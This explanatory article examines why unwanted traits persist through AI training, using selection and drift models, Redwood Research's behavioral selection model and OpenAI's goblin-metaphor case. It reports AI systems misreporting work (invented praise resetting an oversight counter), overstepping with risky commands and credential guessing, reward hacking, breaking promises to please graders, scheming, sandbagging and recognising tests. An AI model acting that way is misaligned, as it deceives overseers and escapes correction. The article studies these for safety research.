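# Why unwanted but apparently harmless traits survive AI training and review

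## What it means for an unwanted trait to survive selection

A large language model, which powers chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns from examples to produce text. Besides abilities such as translation and programming, it acquires tendencies, including favouring certain words, answering criticism in a particular way and agreeing readily. Developers intend some of these tendencies and would prefer to avoid others, but their filters and release tests focus on the harmful ones. An unwanted tendency that no test flags as harmful can pass from one version of a model to the next because nothing in the process works against it. Whether it does depends on what developers score, at which stage, and how the scores affect the model.

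### From raw text to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a model into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates, private information and harmful passages. This is the first stage at which developers can apply a harm screen, which is any filter, penalty or test that removes something (a document, a response or a whole model) only if it is judged harmful.

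In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, to improve its predictions on billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text. Nobody rates how it behaves at this stage, and a harm screen can affect it only through the choice of training data.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate chosen responses "written by humans or existing models". A harm screen can remove bad examples from this set. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI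 scores correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the weight given to each affects the model's final behaviour. At this stage, a harm screen is a penalty in the scoring.

Deployment review is the set of tests and decisions that determine whether a trained model is released. In May 2025, OpenAI's review combined automated capability tests, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety tests and small trials with real users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress. Deployment review acts on the whole model, either blocking its release or sending it back for more training.

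After release, developers often put a filter around the model to block harmful requests and answers. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency to produce those answers remains.

Finished models often supply training data for other models. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, and Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, puts the synthetic share of some documented alignment pipelines above 98%. A lineage is a chain of models in which each produces training data for the next. At every link, a harm screen can delete harmful outputs before the next model trains on them. Users also select outputs. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for a prompt,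 and only the ones that users choose to enlarge go into JourneyDB, a public dataset on which later models can train.

### Unwanted, harmful, and harmful according to the test

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines a model's disposition as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. A trait is one such tendency. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a disposition can be largely independent of a system's assigned goal and still affect how the system pursues that goal.

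A trait is unwanted if the developer did not intend it or would rather the model lacked it, and harmful if it damages someone. A model's habit of closing every answer with a proverb may be unwanted but harmless. A harm screen acts on a score rather than on either property directly, and the score can be wrong in both directions. A poor filter may delete harmless dark humour along with real threats, and let through bad advice written in a calm tone.

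The score also depends on expression, the appearance of a trait in outputs, which can change separately from the trait's presence inside the model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that, in one lineage, a trait planted with text about owls appeared in 56% of test responses after one generation and 21% after ten, while a measurement of the model's internal activity fell much less.

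Some traits pass a harm screen because they are harmless, like the proverbs. Others do harm, but less than the threshold. Anthropic found an example while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. Someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that drew no human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had invented, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. One wrong count is a minor error, but such a counter is meant to show when nobody is watching the alerts.

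A seriously harmful trait can also fail to appear during testing. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed the model. Tests can also miss a trait because it is rare. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses has about a 90% chance of never occurring in a test of 10,000, and Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations.

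Finally, a trait can be harmless where the developer tests it and harmful somewhere else. In another of Anthropic's cases, the model began an unrelated operation with a command to delete "/dev/null", a special file on many computers that discards whatever programs write to it. On an ordinary user account the command normally fails, but with administrator rights it removes a file that much other software relies on. Anthropic classed both this case and the invented praise as "somewhat harmless but erratic behaviors", which occurred in fewer than 0.001% of monitored completions. The label fits what happened, but it is a poor guide to what the same habits would do under other conditions.

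### The argument and its gap

Selection is any process that makes a trait more or less common because of how the behaviour it produces is scored. Hammond and colleagues count the algorithm that adjusts the weights as the most conspicuous selection pressure on today's systems, and add the choices of developers, users and regulators about which models to keep, copy or ban. The argument for the survival of harmless-looking traits is short:

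1. Selection changes how common a trait is only through scores of the behaviour that the trait produces.
2. A harm screen scores harm.
3. The trait in question does not change the harm score.
4. So the harm screen does not make the trait less common.

Selection works through scores, and a harm screen scores harm, nearly by definition. Whether a given trait affects the harm score is an empirical question, and even a trait that has nothing to do with harm in itself can affect it. If a joking tone tends to come with crude remarks, a penalty on crude remarks will also make jokes less common.

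The conclusion also applies only to the harm screen. The same responses receive scores for helpfulness, correctness and popularity, and a trait that does not affect the harm score can raise or lower any of these. A trait is neutral only if it changes none of the scores used in selection.

A lack of pressure against a trait also doesn't explain how the model came to have it. One source is human writing. Hammond and colleagues note that models trained on human text and human feedback can exhibit human biases. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the influence of pretraining can outlast later training, partly because reinforcement learning cannot reward or penalise behaviour that never comes up. Responses from older models are another likely source. A third is accidental rewards. Anthropic reports that some of the practice environments in which Fable 5.1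 learned to operate a computer rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and that the guessing then spread to other computer-use environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training runs. Credential guessing is not harmless, but a harmless habit could arise in the same way, and its discovery would be less likely to prompt an audit.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that a trait will last. Supervised fine-tuning on responses that lack a trait makes the model less likely to show it, regardless of the harm screen. Kaplan cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data weakened a model's safety training. If later training can weaken a disposition that developers worked to instil, it can presumably also weaken a quirk that nobody tried to preserve.

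### A toy model

Suppose a model shows some trait in 20% of its responses. In each round, it writes a large batch of responses, a harm screen rejects some, and developers train the next version on the rest. The screen rejects a fraction *a* of the responses with the trait and a fraction *b* of those without it.

If *p* is the trait's prevalence at the start of a round, then responses that have the trait and pass make up *p*(1 − *a*) of the batch. Responses that lack it and pass make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the trait among the survivors, and a model that copies the surviving mixture exactly will have those odds in the next round:

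new odds = old odds × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

A prevalence of 20% means one response with the trait for every four without it, or odds of 0.25. Suppose the screen rejects 5% of responses without the trait (*b* = 5%). These numbers are hypothetical.

| Share of trait responses rejected (*a*) | Other reward for the trait | Odds multiplied each round by | Prevalence after 1 round | Prevalence after 10 rounds |
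|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 0.105 | 2.6% | practically 0% |
| 6% | none | 0.989 | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| 5% | none | 1 | 20% | 20% (in expectation) |
| 5% | odds × 1.2 | 1.2 | 23.1% | 61% |

A trait that the screen rejects as harmful nine times in ten is nearly gone after one round. If the screen rejects a trait at the same rate as everything else, the trait's prevalence doesn't change, even though the screen is working as its designers intended. The 6% row applies to traits that do a little harm. The screen selects against such a trait, but so weakly that its prevalence would take about 77 rounds to fall from 20% to 10%.

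In the last row, some other part of training favours the trait, perhaps because users rate responses with it slightly higher. This raises the trait's share of responses by only three percentage points in the first round, but after ten rounds the trait appears in most responses. Just to cancel that advantage, the screen would have to reject about 21% of responses with the trait, more than four times the rate at which it rejects the others.

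Developers use a procedure much like one of these rounds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it rejection sampling. The model writes completions to a set of prompts, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) ranks them, and developers fine-tune the starting model on the best ones. The reward model ranks by general quality, not harm alone, so a trait can gain or lose in more ways than in the toy model.

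Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the mathematics for this more general case. In their model, someone draws several outputs and picks one with probability proportional to *e*^reward, and the next model trains on the picks. Each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that is the same for all outputs with equal reward. With a very large number of candidates, this factor becomes *e*^reward divided by the current average of *e*^reward. The multiplier of 1.2 in the toy model would then correspond to a reward advantage of about 0.18.

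Two outputs with equal rewards always get the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if every round uses only picked outputs, those below the highest reward eventually disappear, while those that share the highest reward keep the relative proportions they had in the original model. Even selection taken to its limit therefore preserves neutral differences among the highest-reward outputs. The proof assumes that the model can reproduce any distribution of outputs and that the training data has no sampling error, and real training meets neither condition.

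### Drift around the neutral case

Sampling error is what "in expectation" in the table leaves room for. Developers train on a finite number of responses, and by luck a few more or a few less than 20% of them will have the trait. The next model starts from that new figure, and luck acts again. Population geneticists call such change drift, and their standard description of it is the Wright–Fisher process, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. (Kaplan uses "drift" more widely, for any change in disposition.)

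Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calculates how drift affects words in a body of text that models write and then learn from. If *M* fresh samples replace the whole body of text, a word with share *μ* has the same expected share in the next round, with variance *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*M*, and its chance of disappearing is (1 − *μ*)^*M*. Drift is therefore much more likely to eliminate a rare trait than a common one. In the toy model, with 1,000 surviving responses a round, a neutral trait that shows in one response in 1,000 has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single round. A neutral trait at 20% typically moves by about 1.3 percentage points per round and has practically no chance of vanishing in one.

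If nothing else intervened, drift would eventually carry every neutral trait to 0% or 100%. Drift doesn't change a trait's expected share of responses, so a trait that starts at 20% has a 20% chance of ending up in every response. But this takes a long time. By the formula Gilestro uses, the expected diversity in a lineage shrinks by a fraction 1/*n* per round, where *n* is the size of the sample, so with 1,000 responses it takes about 690 rounds to halve.

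Real networks do not copy their samples exactly. Gilestro found that small text-like sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, and so lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that drift alone predicted the loss of rare words very closely in a simple model built on three-word sequences. A pretrained transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, lost more of them than drift predicts at the first copy and fewer afterwards. These results concern rare words and image types, and a disposition such as a joking tone, which shows in many different words, may behave differently.

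Gilestro models fresh human text as immigration, a steady supply from outside that keeps restoring what drift removes. In that model, ten real samples per generation preserve about 95% of the source's diversity, however large the inherited sample is. This supply helps preserve habits found in human writing but dilutes those that human writing lacks. If human text made up a tenth of each round's training data, a trait absent from human writing would fall from 20% to about 7% in ten rounds, even if selection neither favored nor penalized it.

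Drift also makes weak selection hard to detect. With 1,000 surviving responses a round, chance alone typically moves a neutral trait by about 4 percentage points over ten rounds, more than twice the fall from 20% to 18.4% that the slightly stricter screen produces. Someone watching a single lineage could not tell whether selection or drift had caused the fall. Kaplan argues that a test which finds no change should state how large a change it could have missed. The method in that study reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, so it would probably miss this fall of 1.6 points.

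## The behavioral selection model: which motivations training keeps

The toy model treats a trait as something that a response either shows or lacks. But the same response can have different causes inside the network. One coding assistant may write tidy code out of habit, while another does so because it has learned that tidy code scores well. As long as tidy code scores well, nobody can tell the two apart by reading their code, and selection through scores favors both equally. If the scoring changes, they may behave very differently.

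In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to predict which of these underlying causes survive training. Mallen acknowledges that their post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, mostly repackages older arguments, but it puts them into a single diagram.

### Patterns, influence and fitness

A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that affects its actions. In a cleaning robot, it might be a circuit that makes the robot more likely to reach out when it sees rubbish nearby. A pattern has a lot of influence if it changes the probabilities of actions substantially and in many contexts. As a rough way to measure this, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and comparing the AI's action probabilities before and after:

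influence in a context = KL(actions without the pattern ‖ actions with it)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an assistant ends 20% of its answers with a proverb. If removing a pattern stops the proverbs altogether, the pattern's influence on whether the assistant adds one is about 0.22. If the removal only lowers the rate to 19%, the influence is about 0.0003.

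Selection favours a pattern when it gains influence, and the pattern's fitness is how much the behaviour it causes contributes to that gain. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to some result X, and an AI with such a motivation is an "X-seeker". X can be large, such as long-term power, or small, such as a closing bracket after every opening one. Describing an AI's motivations here is a way to predict its behaviour, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything resembling a human desire.

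The prediction depends on both fitness and what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which cover everything besides selection that makes a pattern more or less likely. They compare the combination to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis that starts out probable can remain more probable than one that fits the evidence slightly better.

### The causal graph of a coding agent

The main example is an AI that learns to program through reinforcement learning. In each episode (one attempt at a task), its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, the AI's actions affect the test results and the score, and through them the reward. Reward leads to "influence through deployment", because the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to well-rewarded actions. The phrase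 means only that those computations still affect the AI's behaviour once it is in use. One reader thought it suggested a desire for power, and Mallen replied that it did not.

To estimate a motivation's fitness, one finds its goal on the graph and asks whether an AI that pursued this goal competently would also raise its reward. Suppose an AI wants a high reward number in the log files. If its best option is to pass more tests, both the logged number and the reward used in training go up, and training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log directly, only the logged number goes up. The motivation's fitness therefore depends on what the AI can do.

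A hypothetical coding task shows how motivations compare. It has ten tests, one of which mistakenly requires an incorrect output. The reward model gives one point for readable code and another for long, unnecessary comments.

| What the AI pursues | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does what the user wanted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Passing every test | 10 | 1 | 11 |
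| Passing every test and writing long comments | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Reward itself | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Long-term power, with reward as a means to it | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The motivation the developer intended comes last because the scoring is flawed. The three at the bottom earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning on this task cannot select among them.

### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

Each of the three represents a type that is maximally fit in this graph. Fitness-seekers pursue their own selection or something that directly causes it. The standard example is the reward-seeker, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several others, including the influence-seeker, which pursues continued influence over the AI's behaviour even when that means getting less reward. In theory, developers could distinguish the two with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the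 AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even though it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker would decline to avoid detection.

Schemers pursue something that they can only get by being selected. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might behave well in training so that it can later gain power and make them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation and has gone through standard training. Mallen and Shlegeris note that scheming can reduce fitness. A schemer may lose its influence by doing deliberately poor safety research or by mistaking a trap for a real opportunity.

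A kludge is a bundle of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward, like the pairing of tests and long comments in the table. Its parts can be goals, rules or habits, and each needs to correlate with reward only in the situations where it is active. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model from Anthropic's research that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in ordinary chat. They expect very piecemeal bundles to do badly in unfamiliar environments, because the AI may know what would score well there without having a habit that achieves it, and training would then strengthen more general motivations such as reward-seeking. But if developers use only a handful of reward types, one narrow motivation for each may be enough.

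The difference matters after training. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen used the example of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. If a general drive for reward causes the hacking, a more capable AI with the same drive might look for reward in new and dangerous ways. An AI that cheats out of habits tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue such strategies competently.

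Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for the general drive to seek reward. They trained two copies of a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With a checkpoint from late in training, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

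The effect extended to trivial style choices, such as using double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly chose what the grader supposedly preferred as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. These checkpoints had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model may reason about graders on agentic tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler rules in a chat.

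### Why less fit motivations keep influence

Real training rarely pushes an AI all the way to the highest possible reward. Carlsmith uses the term "slack" for how far an AI can fall short of that maximum and still be a plausible product of training. If 12 points are possible, an AI that earns 10 is unlikely to come out of training with little slack, but quite possible if there is a lot. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning leaves more slack than pretraining.

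A motivation can also survive because training never covers the situations in which it would lower reward. Carlsmith imagines an AI that earns reward for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold objects. An AI that wants anything golden does as well there as one that wants only gold coins. Longer or more intense training reduces slack, but it doesn't separate these two motivations. To do that, developers would have to add something like a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than a coin.

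Reinforcement learning cannot act on behaviour that never comes up, and it acts only weakly on behaviour that is rare. Suppose an AI shows some behaviour with probability *p*, and earns an average reward of *r*₁ with it and *r*₀ without it. In the simplest case, training adjusts a single number, the logarithm of the behaviour's odds, and the average push on that number is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

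The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for a behaviour that appears in a fifth of responses, but about 0.00001 for one that appears in one response in 100,000, so the same advantage in reward reinforces the rarer behaviour 16,000 times more weakly. (Rarity made no difference in the toy odds calculation because each new version copied the surviving mixture exactly instead of taking a small step towards higher reward.) Mallen and Shlegeris think many models probably finish training without some kinds of reward hacking that the rewards would favour because the models never tried them.

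The push is just as weak when almost every response shows the behaviour. If an AI opens 99,999 answers in 100,000 with a compliment, training has almost no answers without one to compare them with. An ingrained habit can then persist even though it reduces the reward.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) extends this argument from actions to motives. Several motives can lead to the same successful action, and the reward strengthens whichever was active at the time. The post cites an experiment in which training on correct solutions still increased reward hacking when the reasoning behind those solutions dwelt on exploits. It calls the evidence for its wider argument suggestive, because no experiment has cleanly separated the effects of motives from those of actions.

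Even when an AI's behaviour lowers its score, training may change its beliefs rather than its motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a well-meaning AI that loses points because it won't write a fixed answer into its code to satisfy a faulty test. Training might make the AI want to satisfy faulty tests. Or it might leave the AI's wish to help intact and give it the false belief that developers like fixed answers.

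### Implicit priors

The most obvious prior is pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) tested how far a model's tendencies depend on what its training data says about AI. Training on synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made models misbehave more, while documents about well-behaved AI made them misbehave less. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) points out that this work did not cover frontier models or their reasoning training, so how much of the effect would survive in those models remains an open question.

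Mallen and Shlegeris list other priors, some of which conflict:

- Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since a single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits.
- Speed may favour kludges, since a habit needs less reasoning than a plan.
- Schemers may benefit from sheer numbers, because a great many long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.
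- Intended motivations may have an advantage because developers describe them to the AI so prominently.

Another prior comes from disuse. A schemer seeks reward only as a means to another goal, so it needs some extra circuitry to stop seeking reward when reward no longer serves that goal. If training never uses this circuitry, it may decay and leave an ordinary reward-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris expect heavier selection to eventually outweigh the influence of pretraining, but not the effect of disuse.

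In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen (2026) describe a case in which a prior might decide which motivation training keeps. Pretraining text often refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its running copies were one individual. Early in reinforcement learning, an AI might therefore pursue reward for every copy, not just for its own current episode. They argue that this wider aim may survive if selection against it is weak or absent.

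Motivations that are active only in certain contexts get similar protection. If an assistant has an odd habit only when it discusses gardening, and its reinforcement learning never covers gardening, no reward acts on the habit directly. Training on other subjects can still change the habit by accident, because the same weights produce all of the AI's behaviour.

### Developer tests as a second round of selection

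The causal graph leaves out deployment review and the retraining that follows a failed test. Developers consider evaluation results, the model's written reasoning, records of its use, and their own impressions from working with it. Mallen and Shlegeris call this cycle of testing and retraining "developer iteration" and think earlier discussions paid too little attention to it.

Training can reward behaviour that developers' tests select against. An AI that exploits a faulty test in training earns more reward, but developers may retrain it if they notice. A strict reward-seeker is then no longer maximally fit, because it would fail a sound test. Ideally, training and testing together favour the motivations developers intended, because a motivation has to do well in both.

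Selection can also favour faults that the tests miss. If 10 candidate models have a conspicuous fault and 10 have a subtle one, tests that catch nine in ten of the conspicuous faults and one in ten of the subtle ones will let through one conspicuously faulty model and nine subtly faulty ones. The share of faulty models with the subtle fault therefore rises from half to nine in ten. Redwood Research fears that repeated rounds of such selection will replace reward-seekers, which developers can probably spot at first, with influence-seekers or schemers, which they may not spot.

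When a model fails a test, developers usually retrain it. If the training situations closely resemble the test, the model may learn to behave well only in that test, or become better at recognising tests. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from an earlier study, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Redwood Research argues that keeping the test itself out of training is not enough, because other changes to training can also make a model better at avoiding notice.

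Carlsmith, by contrast, considers these outer rounds weak enough next to the training algorithm to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. That seems right when developers only choose among finished models, since they might compare eight candidates while the algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch of responses. But when a failed test leads to new training data or a new penalty, the algorithm applies the correction at full strength, and developers decide what to correct. For harmless-looking traits, these changes to training probably matter more than the choice among finished models. A developer who regards a quirk as harmless has little reason to change the training because of it, even when every test reveals it.

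### Objections

The graph describes a single typical episode, so it leaves out the order of events, which matters if training is path-dependent. For example, an AI that stops cheating after being caught a few times early on may never discover a subtler version of the same cheat that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible and accept that their approach won't help much if it is common.

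The evidence on whether the path of training matters is mixed. Carlsmith discusses work by Chris Mingard and collaborators in which training behaved roughly like a random draw from all the networks that perform well, which would make the path irrelevant. In other experiments, training the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data produced versions that generalised very differently. Carlsmith notes that the two findings are compatible, since random draws differ from one another, but guesses that the path matters. If it does, an unwanted habit could also last by becoming nearly universal early in training, leaving few responses without it for later training to reward.

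Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the model also leaves out reflection. An AI may reflect on its own aims and revise them, and Habryka expects this to be among the main forces shaping the motivations of powerful AIs. In the May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might even be the dominant cause. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection on our ancestors' behaviour, and AIs with better memory and more communication between copies could go through something similar while in use. Mallen still considers the approach useful in the short to medium term, partly because current AIs tend to lose coherence over very long contexts, but this defence does not cover later systems. An AI that examined its own harmless quirk might drop it or build on it, and we could not tell which from its training scores.

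Another worry is that the approach can explain anything. In a footnote to the original post, Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their definition of motivation fits any behaviour, since one can always say that an AI was seeking the action it took. They regard this as an advantage, because it lets them describe goals and mindless habits in the same terms. Implicit priors make the approach even more flexible, because they can explain the survival of any unfit motivation that selection does not.

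Making predictions therefore takes more than the definition. It requires a particular graph and a claim about priors, both stated in advance. For instance, someone might predict that a habit that lowers reward will fade faster if developers make the AI try alternatives more often, and an experiment could prove this wrong. The o3 results fit the expectation that more reinforcement learning strengthens reward-seeking, but they are weak support for the approach as a whole, because its proponents could have said that o3 had become a kludge if reward-seeking had stayed flat.

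### A motivation that no score touches

Suppose a coding agent prefers to name its variables after birds. The code runs equally well, the reward model scores it the same, and no developer's test checks variable names. In the formula above, *r*₁ equals *r*₀, so the average push is zero however often the preference appears. The preference is neutral, so its influence at the end of training depends on its initial strength, drift, and changes that training makes for other reasons.

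Carlsmith describes a similar but more alarming case, and credits the idea to Katja Grace. Once a schemer is seeking reward as a means to an end, it scores the same whether its ultimate goal is to make paperclips or staples. The content of the goal can then "float around" during training, or shift under pressures such as regularisation, which discourages unnecessarily large weights. Likewise, a preference that doesn't affect any score may last a long time, but nothing protects it from change.

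Such a preference need not be dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) attributes the danger of easily satisfied, unintended preferences to incentives to get around developers' control. But the preference's effect on reward may not stay neutral. If a later reward model gives points for playful code, using bird names will raise the score, just as overselling finished work can when a grader trusts the agent's summary.

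Drift has no preferred direction, so a neutral preference should not spread in run after run. If bird names went from 1% of programs to 30% over several rounds of training, and did so again when developers repeated the run, the names probably raised some score or were tied to something else that did.

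## OpenAI's goblin metaphors: a rewarded habit that spread

OpenAI has described a real case much like the imagined rise in bird names. From late 2025, its models used "goblin", "gremlin" and other creature words in more and more of their metaphors. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 quoted lines from ChatGPT such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to an unintended effect of rewarding a playful style.

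### The search for the cause

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Developers notice many other faults when a test score falls or a training metric jumps, but neither had happened here. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming and seems to have left the habit alone.

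With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger rise. This time OpenAI found a pattern in ChatGPT's "personalities", optional settings that change the model's style through a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses accounted for the remaining 33.3%, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

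Some of that gap could come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. To avoid this problem, OpenAI next compared responses the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, using its coding agent, Codex, to help compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the others. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

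OpenAI doesn't give the size of this advantage, but it need not have been large. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, using figures from OpenAI's chart, reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, about 40-fold. In the earlier toy model, a reward that multiplied a trait's odds by 1.2 each round would make a rare trait 40 times as common in about 20 rounds.

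OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and when employees tried it in Codex, they immediately noticed the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

### A reward without an opposing penalty

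At least under the Nerdy prompt, responses containing goblin metaphors earned more reward on average, so reinforcement learning made the metaphors more common. A harm screen would not normally reject them, and OpenAI mentions no other score that counted against them. The case resembles the last row of the toy table.

A more accurate harm screen would not have flagged the goblin metaphors either. The people who examined the habit in November could have acted on other grounds, such as taste or how fast it was increasing. But they saw a small oddity in one model, and the strongest evidence of a problem was the habit's growth across several models.

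### Transfer beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it does not by itself explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked creature words during training and found that as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

Shared weights offer a simple explanation for the spread. If training raises the odds of "goblin" by adjusting something in the network that contributes to every response, the odds grow by the same factor everywhere. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5%, the share of other responses mentioning them might rise from 0.02% to 0.1%. Users who had never opened the personality menu would then also see five times as many goblins. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI published only relative changes.

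The increase was less even across personalities in actual use. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 737% in the Quirky personality, 265% in Friendly and 64% in Default, and fell in Efficient and Professional. If transfer had been fully proportional, Default would have risen about as steeply as Nerdy. These figures compare released models in use, whereas the other measurement follows samples during training, and OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two. The usage figures suggest that the habit spread mainly to settings with a similar style, or that businesslike prompts suppressed it.

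Whether such a habit spreads may depend on the prompt used in training. In a controlled experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*) taught two small open models to mention goblins by having them imitate example answers, with no reinforcement learning. When the examples came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the models mentioned goblins in 56% and 60% of answers under that prompt, and in 39% and 51% under other prompts. When the examples came with a "playful mentor" prompt, the habit spread much less, and goblin mentions were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others.

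Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour in every context. They argue that training changes this persona when the training prompt resembles the default, but that a more distinctive prompt leads to changes specific to that prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits were generally more confined to the training prompt when it produced internal activity further from the default (the average correlation was 0.72 for one underlying model and 0.59 for the other).

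This result is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, even though Nerdy was itself a playful mentor and its goblin metaphors spread beyond it. A gap in percentage points can hide a large relative change. If a habit rises from almost none to 1% of ordinary answers, it has spread, even if it appears in 60% of playful ones.

Earlier training can also make a habit less confined to the prompt it was taught under. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt and then taught it again under other prompts, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This was partly to be expected, because the first round had already put goblins everywhere. Flattery provided a better test because it was a different behaviour. When the model was taught to flatter users under a specific prompt after goblin training, that habit also spread more widely, and its gap fell from 20.7 points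 to 7.4. If a company trains one model in many stages, a style it once kept within one personality may therefore no longer stay there.

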